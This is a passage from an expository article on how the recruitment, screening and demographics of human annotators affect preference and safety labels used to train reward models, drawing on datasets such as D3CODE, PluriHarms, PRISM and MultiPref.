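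The largest of these datasets for nationality is *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English-language comments. The distribution of ratings varied considerably by country, and participants from China, Brazil and Egypt stood out. Regions disagreed most about comments that mention gender, sexual orientation or religion. For example, a majority found a remark about transgender athletes offensive in North America and Latin America but not in Western Europe or Sub-Saharan Africa. This example is weaker evidence than it seems because a comment could have as few as three raters per region, in which case one person could reverse a regional majority.

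People from the same region disagreed with each other nearly as much as people from different regions did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs from the same region scored between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on the region, and pairs from different regions scored between 0.09 and 0.11. Agreement was low partly because Davani and colleagues deliberately picked many comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They recruited people through an online survey panel and included only those who reported a high level of English. D3CODE therefore compares only the people such a panel can reach in each country, and other residents might differ more, or in other ways.

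### How well groups predict one person's label

A rater's group is a limited predictor of their label, even in the lynching conversation, where the gap was more than 30 points. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be right for about 32 of the 48, compared with about 25 if you guessed "unsafe" for everyone. Race explains about 11% of the variance in this conversation, which Homan and colleagues picked because the groups differed.

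In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Many were borderline requests, such as a question about which objects people most often use to harm themselves. Ten demographic variables and three psychological factors together explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ratings, and those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation did not have clear effects of their own.

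When Li and colleagues added combinations of traits, the share explained rose to 6.9%. Some of that rise is probably due to chance, since the model fitted 24 predictors to only 100 people. Features of the prompts, such as whether a request involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

Sap and colleagues collected toxicity ratings that can be used to compare demographics with attitudes. They also asked participants about their politics and measured racist beliefs with a psychological questionnaire. The first three rows below show the squares of the correlations they report and the difference between Black and White participants, converted to the same measure.

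| Study | What people judged | Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Offensiveness of five prejudiced posts, averaged | Race, Black or White | about 1% |
| | | Political leaning | 14% |
| | | Racist beliefs | 26% |
| Li and colleagues | Harmfulness of single prompts | Demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| | | The same traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
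| | | Features of the prompt | 27.3% |

The two studies are not directly comparable, because averaging over five posts removes some of the randomness in single ratings. The questionnaire on racist beliefs is also close in subject to the posts, so its strong link to the ratings is unsurprising. Still, within the same study and for the same posts, attitudes predicted the ratings far better than race did. A developer who balances a pool of annotators by race could easily leave it lopsided in attitudes.

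Homan and colleagues report a much higher figure, about 28%, for a statistical model that includes demographics. But that model also includes the round of data collection, and the last round used different conversations, so demographics could account for only a small part of the 28%.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether demographics help predict an individual's labels. They combined five datasets, including DICES and the offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, containing about 148,000 labels from 2,614 people. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the same kind of output layer as a reward model, to predict how a particular person would label a text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

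When the training data included other labels from the same people, demographics improved the model's predictions somewhat. Each person's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no further gain. For people who were not in the training data, demographics barely helped.

They then worked out why demographics had seemed useful in the first test. Nearly all of the gain came from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the dataset, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had been using the demographic description as a substitute for the ID number, and had learned very little about how, say, older women rate emails.

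Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the cause may be small demographic effects rather than a weakness of language models. They cite a 2024 analysis by Hu and Collier in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in each of several datasets. They also mention a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues that found the opposite, that demographics were more useful than IDs, so the result may depend on the dataset. All the annotators in the five datasets lived in the United States, which leaves open whether nationality would have predicted more.

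A person's own past labels are a better guide to how they will label. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average. With the whole pool's average ratings instead, they were off by 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 with no ratings.

### Disagreement or careless labeling?

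Some apparent disagreement may not be a difference of opinion, because people misread, get bored, or answer questions on which they have no view. If these errors are random, they do fairly little harm to the scores. If they are also equally common in both groups, they can hide a difference between the groups but can't create one. Suppose a fifth of each group's labels in the invented example were coin tosses. Group X's share for A would fall from 60% to 58%, and group Y's would rise from 45% to 46%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 12, and each group would still favor the response it favored before.

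In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how unstable labels are. They searched PRISM, an international dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, about 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. That figure is rough because it depends on one researcher's judgment of which prompts were equivalent.

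This instability is part of the reason demographics explain so little of the variation in labels. A person's age or race cannot explain why they give different answers to the same question. Demographics must therefore explain a larger share of the stable differences between people than of the total variation, though nobody has measured how much larger. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographics barely predict who is inconsistent, so carelessness in one group is unlikely to be the main cause of group differences.

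Filtering out inconsistent annotators reportedly reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, but that figure may combine two separate counts. In a simulation with pools of five annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed another 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

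"Inconsistent" also has a special meaning in this test. No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm. They compared this with the variation across random sets of prompts rated by the same person. But because Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous, someone who distinguishes carefully between a mild and a severe request on the same theme would also get a high inconsistency score.

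The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Keeping only the more consistent half would therefore raise the pool's average by roughly 6.5 points. It would also remove many of the lenient raters, and it is hard to know whether they were careless or really thought the prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

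Other quality checks can change a pool in similar ways. Of the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed from DICES, 14 were men, although men made up only half of the original pool. The researchers looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, which are reasonable signs of carelessness. But Homan and colleagues, who worked with the same data, also list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. They inspected people's response patterns before removing anyone. Without that step, removing people for frequent disagreement would exclude those with sincere minority views along with the careless ones.

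Errors in the same direction would do more damage than random ones, because collecting more labels would not cancel them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' choices in one direction, but they have not yet tested this.

Consistency checks also miss people who reliably answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could still label consistently. A difference between countries could also come from how people understand the word "offensive" rather than from what they tolerate. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half use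 their own. Comparing the two halves could show how much of the gap between regions disappears with a shared definition.

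## What did the PRISM dataset show about choosing whom to ask?

The PRISM dataset, in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting their own ratings, is closer to the labels that train reward models than ratings of offensiveness are. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people in many countries to rate chatbot responses and recorded who gave each rating. They then tested how the outcome would change if different people gave the ratings.

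The PRISM data was collected between November 22 and December 22, 2023, so the models are long out of date and it no longer matters which of them ranked first. The evidence about differences between people is still relevant.

### From survey to ratings

The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Each filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted chatbots to behave. Then 1,396 of them chatted with the models, producing 8,011 conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something people in their community disagree on.

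In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt and saw unlabeled responses from up to four models, drawn at random from 21. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses per turn for the participant to rate. Unlike the InstructGPT contractors, participants received no instructions about what makes a response good.

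A rating holds more information than a preference label. If someone rates one response 80 and another 30, a developer can tell that they preferred the first by a wide margin. But people may use the scale differently, so a 70 from one person may mean the same as a 50 from another.

### The people Prolific could reach

Kirk and colleagues recruited all participants through Prolific, a platform where people take part in online studies for pay. For the United States and the United Kingdom, they used samples that Prolific matches to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 31 smaller recruitment drives, nearly every one limited to a single country, with quotas to stop a few countries from dominating. They balanced these smaller samples by gender where they could.

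Without quotas, the sample would have been far more lopsided. About 100,600 Prolific workers spoke fluent English and lived in the country where they were born, and nearly 70% of them were in the US or the UK. All 6,584 of those in Africa lived in South Africa, and only 32 workers lived in Asia outside the Middle East. Quotas can rebalance the countries in a sampling frame but cannot add missing ones, and no participant reported living in India, China or Nigeria.

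The region names can therefore be misleading. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East were born in Israel. Sixty participants were born in the rest of Asia, but no more than 18 still lived there, all in Japan or South Korea. The others had moved away but were still in the sample because Prolific's records of where people lived were sometimes out of date, and Kirk and colleagues kept everyone who took part.

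Even the census samples were only roughly representative. The American one had too many White and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues dropped participants to bring the combinations of age, gender and ethnicity closer to the census, but an exact match would have required fractions of people, such as 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24 in a sample of 300. The smaller samples had 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK, and some groups' shares still differed from the census by as much as 7 percentage points.

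### What participants said they wanted

Before chatting with any model, participants rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot, from 0 (strongly disagree that the quality is important) to 100 (strongly agree).

| It is important that the model … | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful and relevant | 89.4 | 14.4 |
| is factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 |
| writes well and coherently | 86.7 | 16.3 |
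| is safe | 80.2 | 25.2 |
| summarizes several viewpoints | 75.7 | 20.0 |
| is creative and inspiring | 69.6 | 22.1 |
| learns from conversations and feels personalized | 67.9 | 24.6 |
| reflects the participant's values or culture | 54.3 | 26.3 |

Nearly all PRISM participants wanted helpful, factual and well-written responses, but they disagreed about whether a chatbot should share their values. Their answers to that question formed a rough bell curve around the middle. Those who wanted a chatbot to reflect a culture differed on which one. In a box for other comments, one person asked for sensitivity to indigenous views and another wanted the model to "reflect Western cultural norms". Some people wanted it to seem more human, while others wanted it to be open about being a machine.

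People who agree that accuracy is important can still disagree about which response is accurate, so the make-up of an annotator pool may matter for accuracy as well as for values. The survey answers were also only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular responses, possibly because many conversations never raised the issue in question. For example, someone who cares about safety may have discussed only recipes.

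### Different topics, and different ratings of the same response

PRISM participants wrote the prompts and rated the responses, so the choice of participants could affect both. In their first case study, Kirk and colleagues used software to sort about 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, such as abortion, cooking and climate change. For each topic, they estimated how the likelihood of raising it varied with a person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, holding the other traits and the type of conversation constant.

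Of the 638 estimated effects of these traits, 73 (11%) were statistically significant at the 1% level. If the traits made no difference, about six would have been. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to discuss gender and LGBTQ+ issues. Older people raised elections and travel more often than the youngest adults did, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. However, the whole statistical model explained only 3% of the variance on average, even with the type of conversation included, so here too a person's group predicts little about what they will do.

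People from different backgrounds also often asked the same questions. Kirk and colleagues found 273 clusters of opening prompts with nearly the same meaning. In 84% of the clusters, the people were at least roughly as diverse as a random group of the same size. For example, 14 people asked whether God exists, and half of them were religious.

The overlap showed that people disagree even when they ask about the same thing. In 40 cases, two or more participants rated an identical response to an identical prompt, and the highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. Eight people who typed "hello" got the same one-line greeting, and their ratings ranged from 21 to 100. When the same person rated identical responses, the ratings were only about 6 points apart.

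That contrast probably exaggerates how much of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste. The identical responses rated by one person nearly always appeared together on the screen, which made it easy to give them the same rating. The repeat ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined sometimes differed by much more. People also use sliders differently, which may explain most of the disagreement when they are rating a greeting. Still, the 35-point gaps show that giving everyone the same prompt would not make their ratings agree.

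### Model rankings and the size of the sample

In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues examined whether different people prefer different models. They used a subset of 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. They turned the ratings of the opening responses into head-to-head results, counting any two ratings within 5 points as a tie.

To combine the results, they used a method related to Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. Start with any model as the current favorite and pick a challenger at random. Replace the favorite with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against it, and then pick another challenger. A model's score is the share of time it spends as the favorite if this goes on forever. If $w_{ji}$ is the share of comparisons that model $j$ wins against model $i$, and there are $n$ models, the scores $\pi$ satisfy

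$$\pi_j=\sum_i \pi_i P_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{w_{ji}}{n-1}\ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ in one step, and $P_{ii}$ is the probability of staying put. (Kirk and colleagues also gave each model a small head start so that a few early results could not dominate.)

If the two groups who disagreed about the mother's move are pooled, with 60% of the pool in group 1, the method gives A a score of 0.43, B 0.46 and C 0.11. B comes first, as it does under the Borda count. But A overtakes B once group 1 makes up about 62% of the pool, whereas under Borda group 1 needs to make up two thirds.

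The model rankings changed with the people in the sample. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among participants from the US, Meta's llama-7b fell seven among those from Asia, and Mistral's mistral-7b rose seven among those from Africa. The rankings also changed with the type of conversation. The open model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Anthropic's claude-2 did the reverse.

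But small samples are noisy. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that almost any of them could have come first. Each pair of models was compared only about 14 times in these samples, against 168 times in the full subset. With 60 people, the most the Asian group could have had, each pair would have been compared about 8 times, and two equally popular models would split those results 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time. A drop of seven places in the Asian group could therefore easily be chance, and most of the people in that group did not live in Asia. The American result is more reliable because it comes from about five times as many people. But it is one of the more striking changes among 21 models and many groups, and striking results picked from many noisy ones tend to be exaggerated.

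A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), has since found clearer differences by age. In it, 23,404 Prolific participants in the US and the UK compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in the UK it came second and tenth for the same age groups. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But balancing a pool of annotators by age may matter more than balancing it by ethnicity.

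Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two anonymous models. Fourteen models appeared in both datasets. To compare them fairly, the researchers drew 80 head-to-head results for each pair of models from each dataset and repeated the draw 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while open models such as zephyr-7b ranked significantly higher.

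The difference in rankings may not be due to PRISM's more diverse participants, because the prompts also differed. Chatbot Arena's users brought more coding and other practical tasks, while PRISM's participants asked more questions about politics and values. PRISM also told the models to keep their responses to about 50 words, which could have changed the rankings. Chatbot Arena's users are anonymous and self-selected, as Petrova and colleagues point out, so there is no good way to match them with similar people in PRISM.

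Features of the responses also affected their ratings. Refusing to answer lowered a rating by about 9 points and line breaks lowered it by about 11, while a numbered or bulleted list raised it by about 7. Together with length and a few other features, these explained only 6% of the variance in ratings.

### One group chooses for everyone

The third case study comes closest to the situation of an annotator pool, whose members make choices that affect other people. Kirk and colleagues simulated it in four steps:

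1. Draw a group of deciders. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole US sample, or 100 people who were all men, all White, or all aged 45 and over.
2. Average the deciders' ratings of each model, and choose the model with the highest average.
3. Impose that model on a wider population, and calculate the average rating that its members had given the model.
4. Repeat with new deciders many times, to see how good or bad the outcome tends to be.

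In symbols, if $\bar R_s(m)$ is the average rating that a group $s$ gives to model $m$, the deciders choose $m^*$ and a population $p$ receives welfare $W$:

$$m^*(s)=\arg\max_m \bar R_s(m),\qquad W_p(s)=\bar R_p\big(m^*(s)\big)$$

Suppose men rate model X at 70 and model Y at 68 on average, while women rate X at 60 and Y at 68. A group of men chooses X. The men gain 2 points compared with Y, and the women lose 8.

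Smaller groups of deciders were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Drawing the deciders from only one group also tended to lower welfare for people outside it. Kirk and colleagues found that 100 men made worse choices for the US population as a whole than 100 people drawn from everyone. Here "worse" means that, for any target average rating, the men were no more likely to choose a model that reached it, and for some targets they were less likely.

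The result was different when all the deciders were White. A group of 100 White deciders did better than a representative 100 for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not White. The average could still rise because White people made up most of the population. For example, if 70% of a population gains 2 points and the other 30% loses 3, the average rises by half a point. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the all-White pool and would not see that it left people who were not White less satisfied.

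These results probably overstate the harm to outsiders, because Kirk and colleagues measured welfare on the same few hundred people from whom they drew the deciders. When a mixed group decides, some of the women whose ratings count toward women's welfare have also helped to choose the model. If a few of them happened to get good responses from a model and rated it highly, those ratings both help it get chosen and raise its measured welfare for women. When only men decide, women don't get this advantage, so they would seem to do worse even if men and women had the same tastes. Testing the chosen model on people who could not have been deciders would remove this bias.

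Kirk and colleagues list other reasons for caution. The samples were too small to be representative on unmatched traits, such as income. Groups may also choose different models because they talk about different things, and the simulation cannot separate that from a difference in taste. However, the results were similar in the UK sample and when the researchers replaced average ratings with how often people chose each model, a measure that does not depend on how people use the slider.

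By that second measure, even the most popular model in the US sample was the top choice in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared. It usually appeared with three others, so picking at random would have made it the top choice about 25% of the time. Its share would have been lower against all 20 of its rivals at once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone in a population. The same person could choose a model in one conversation and reject it in the next, so the 45% does not mean that 55% of people had a different favorite.

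### What these experiments could not test

About 99% of PRISM's text is in English, and every participant read instructions in English, so a Mexican participant represents English-speaking Mexicans who do paid online studies. Pay may also have affected what people rated highly, because someone paid to chat for an hour might prefer a provocative model to a useful one. Kirk and colleagues could not rule this out.

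Participants could also choose only among the responses the models gave them. Developers had already trained most of those models to behave in certain ways, so the ratings could not show a preference for something none of them did. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) later addressed several of these limits. Its researchers generated responses to differ from one another, because they had found ordinary responses too alike to reveal many preferences. In their dataset, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM has such overlap only where participants happened to ask the same thing.

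Kirk and colleagues did not train a reward model in any of the three case studies. They write that the ideal experiment, training a separate model on each group's feedback and measuring how other groups fared with it, was beyond the scope of their paper. Instead, the deciders chose one finished model for every purpose. A reward model can learn a group's preferences separately for different kinds of prompt, so the pool's effect could be larger or smaller than in the simulation. Researchers have since trained chatbots on PRISM ratings. In one such study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that adapting a chatbot to each person's own ratings added little beyond training it on everyone's.

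## Does the way annotators are recruited and screened change the labels?

Kirk and colleagues could draw their deciders at random because everyone had already taken part. But a developer's annotators have joined a platform, accepted the task, passed any screening and done well enough to stay, and some label far more than others. At each selection step, the people who remain may prefer different responses from those who leave.

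Suppose a share $p$ of the people who could take part prefers response A to response B. At step $k$, a fraction $a_k$ of those who prefer A continues, and a fraction $b_k$ of those who prefer B. For the last step, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the average number of labels each person supplies. Since the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, the effects of the steps add up:

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\sum_k \ln\frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

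If people are evenly split between responses A and B, but those who prefer A are 10% more likely to continue at each of five steps, A ends up with 62% of the labels and a score 0.48 higher than B's. If this happens equally across demographic groups, the final pool can match the population on every demographic trait and still give different labels. Losing most of the candidates does little harm if people leave at the same rate whichever response they prefer.

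### Where people drop out

Screening requirements can greatly reduce the number of eligible annotators on a platform. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,000 Americans, half through Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and half through Prolific. Participants judged whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different groups alike. The researchers required MTurk participants to have completed at least 5,000 tasks. The same requirement would have left just over 300 eligible people on Prolific, so they lowered it to 1,000 there.

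They also warned people about offensive comments and let them withdraw, though without pay. The people most upset by such comments are probably the most likely to decline. Nobody knows how those people would have labeled the comments, so the size of the effect on the labels is unknown.

On MTurk, the first 500 submissions arrived within four hours, but Lerner and colleagues accepted only 140 of them. A short entry test raised the acceptance rate from 28% to 65%, but the next 203 submissions took about three weeks to arrive, so the researchers dropped the test.

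Rejecting so many people is risky, because sincere answers can look careless. About 8.5% of the final annotators wanted equal treatment for every pair of comments, and many of them explained in writing that they opposed moderation altogether. Researchers often remove annotators for giving the same answer throughout, as Aroyo and colleagues did with some raters in DICES.

A team can also discard items instead of annotators, a choice that practitioners discuss in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026). Removing an annotator may remove a viewpoint, but if the team instead discards the items annotators disagree on, it loses the comparisons most affected by who is in the pool.

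Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reviewed their most productive MTurk workers and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. In their demographic survey, 11% of the 28 selected workers were 45 or older, compared with 39% of 115 general workers. Screening for writing probably had the unintended effect of making the pool much younger. The selected group was also less White (68% against 82%), though with 28 people that difference could be due to chance.

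How workers were paid may have affected who labeled the most. MTurk pays per task, and its workers produced data much faster than those on Upwork, where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. MTurk workers supplied about 80% of the data.

### Screening for agreement with the researchers

OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank responses, and compared both with their own judgments. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement and a writing score of 6.

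*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) calls this "a clear selection effect". To see how strong such an effect can be, suppose the candidates are split evenly between the two groups who disagree about the mother's move, and the researchers side with group 1. Most test questions have nothing to do with family, so group 1 agrees with the researchers 80% of the time and group 2 65% of the time.

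If candidates must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 comparisons, about 80% of group 1 passes but only 25% of group 2. This raises group 1's share from 50% to 77%, above the two-thirds at which the reward model switches from B to A. If they had to match on 75 of 100 comparisons, group 1's share would reach about 98%, because a longer test measures agreement more reliably. Screening therefore shifts what the reward model estimates from the candidates' preferences towards the researchers' own, although the researchers supplied none of the training labels.

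Some of this is desirable, since a candidate who overlooks an obvious threat should fail. But an agreement score doesn't show whether a candidate made a mistake or has a different opinion.

There is some evidence that screening had little effect on InstructGPT. Contractors who had taken no screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. However, InstructGPT won about 85% of those comparisons, a margin so large that most groups of annotators would show a similar preference. The unscreened contractors also agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones (77% against 73%), so screening doesn't seem to have made opinions more uniform. The two groups may have labeled different comparisons, though.

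Anthropic did not filter its crowdworkers by agreement. Its researchers checked afterwards how often they agreed with the workers, and Bai and colleagues report a figure of 63%. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mistakenly gives this as agreement among the annotators. Low agreement among annotators would indicate a divided or careless pool, whereas the 63% reflects how much the pool's judgments differed from the developer's.

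Part of the disagreement between the workers and the researchers was probably random error. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the workers' labels, matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the workers did, which would happen if training averaged out some of the workers' mistakes. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unusually hard.

### Mechanical Turk against Prolific

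In their main text, Lerner and colleagues describe the demographics of their two platforms as "very similar" and merge the data, but in their appendix they report "quite different distributions" for age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity.

| Share of annotators | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 27 | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Under 38 | 44.8% | 45.0% |
| Democrat | 52.6% | 53.8% |
| Republican | 16.2% | 24.8% |
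| Independent | 31.2% | 21.4% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 54.6% | 66.6% |
| LGBTQ+ | 20.6% | 14.8% |

The appendix is the better source, but broad categories hide some of the differences. For example, Lerner and colleagues split age at 38, and the platforms have almost exactly the same proportions in each group.

These demographic differences probably had little effect on the labels. For example, the odds of accepting different treatment for the two comments were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high-school education as for graduates, and 0.81 times as high for independents as for Democrats. The study's estimates imply that all the differences between the platforms would together produce a shift of only about 1.5 percentage points.

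The platforms' workers might still differ in ways that demographic questions miss. Lerner and colleagues also justified the merger by noting that annotators disagreed about as much on one platform as on the other. They measured disagreement as $1-\sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is the share of annotators who choose answer $i$. This measure can't show whether the two groups favored the same answers. If 70% of MTurk workers chose one of two answers and 70% of Prolific workers chose the other, it would be 0.42 on both platforms. The entry conditions also differed, and the first MTurk workers had a 12-minute time limit.

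*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) offers a closer comparison, because Prolific and MTurk workers rated the same video clips under similar entry conditions. The platforms' average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 across clips, but Prolific workers marked down frozen frames significantly more. Two pools can therefore agree closely overall and still differ consistently on one kind of item. The MTurk workers had already passed vetting in an earlier study, which may have contributed to the difference. Ratings of picture quality also depend less on values than ratings of advice about family do.

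### Annotators who use AI

Workers can also hand the task to a chatbot, which makes AI systems part of the pool. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms in July and August 2025. Pay was the same, and all participants lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%.

The researchers recorded copying and pasting, and flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, who pasted text for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 83.7% of the 49 MTurk participants and 8% of the 50 on Prolific. None of the Prolific participants had closely related internet addresses, but about 41% of the MTurk participants did, so some of the MTurk participants may not have been independent people.

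Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Their survey also asked for written answers, while a preference label takes one click, so rates of AI use may be quite different for labeling. Only 67% of the flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. Some people may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

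For a reward model, these two habits have different effects. If a share $m$ of the labels comes from an AI system that picks A with probability $q$, the share of labels for A becomes

$$p'=(1-m)\,p+m\,q$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, but an AI system picks B 90% of the time. If the AI supplies 8% of the labels, A wins 56% of comparisons. At 20% the responses tie, and at 83.7% A wins only 18% of comparisons. Random clicking, which picks A half the time ($q=0.5$), would shrink A's lead but not reverse it.

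Suspected AI users gave different answers to six of the survey's nine multiple-choice opinion questions. They were more comfortable, for instance, with drones filming private spaces such as bedrooms. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, so this is also largely a comparison of platforms.

Xu and Malkin asked a separate group on Prolific not to use AI, and their rules for detecting it flagged nobody. On MTurk they disabled copying and pasting instead. Suspected AI use fell to about 28%, but 29% of the responses were then low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. AI can also influence annotators who make the final choice themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels on a subjective task leaned towards a language model's suggestions.

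### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. To avoid having to break ties within a group, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. (The rest of the 23.6% are cases where one group called a tie.)

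Chance alone could produce that many opposite winners. Suppose all four annotators come from a single pool, and each independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time. Two of them both pick it with probability 0.64 and both pick the other response with probability 0.04. Among pairs where each twosome agrees internally, the two twosomes contradict each other at a rate of

$$\frac{2\times 0.64\times 0.04}{(0.64+0.04)^2}\approx 11\%$$

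MultiPref has labels from only two crowdworkers for each pair of responses, so we can't measure how often they would contradict another two crowdworkers. Without that rate, we can't tell how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise.

Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' didn't change the ranking of the six models in the dataset, but it shifted their win rates by around 2 percentage points. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change at least one place in a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. He also warns that because reward models learn from individual labels, they may inherit the disagreements that average out in a ranking. He didn't test this, and random disagreements would largely average out in training too.

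A crowd can come close to an expert on a narrower question. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, had an independent expert label 120 items without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of the items, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The comparison is fairly clean because the expert and the crowd labeled the same items through the same interface, but it involves only one expert and six crowdworkers who had passed a qualification round.

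The gap seems to be wider for emotional support. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same 200 conversations on 21 questions, such as whether a reply validated the other person's feelings. The experts agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did. Across the questions, the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only weakly correlated with the experts' agreement with one another (0.17, compared with 0.67 for a language model's agreement with the experts), which suggests that hard questions were not the main reason for the gap. If crowdworkers consistently accept weaker support, a reward model trained on their labels could learn to do the same, but agreement figures don't show whether crowdworkers were more lenient or stricter than the experts.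 The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of recruitment, because the two groups differed in training too.

Whether experts make better annotators depends on the target population. Users can best judge whether a reply comforted them, but they may overlook a harm that a counselor would notice. Choosing experts may reduce mistakes, but it also changes whose preferences the labels represent.

A platform's expertise filter may not find experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other Prolific workers and 80.8% for local students with a background in English.

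### Separating the people from the task

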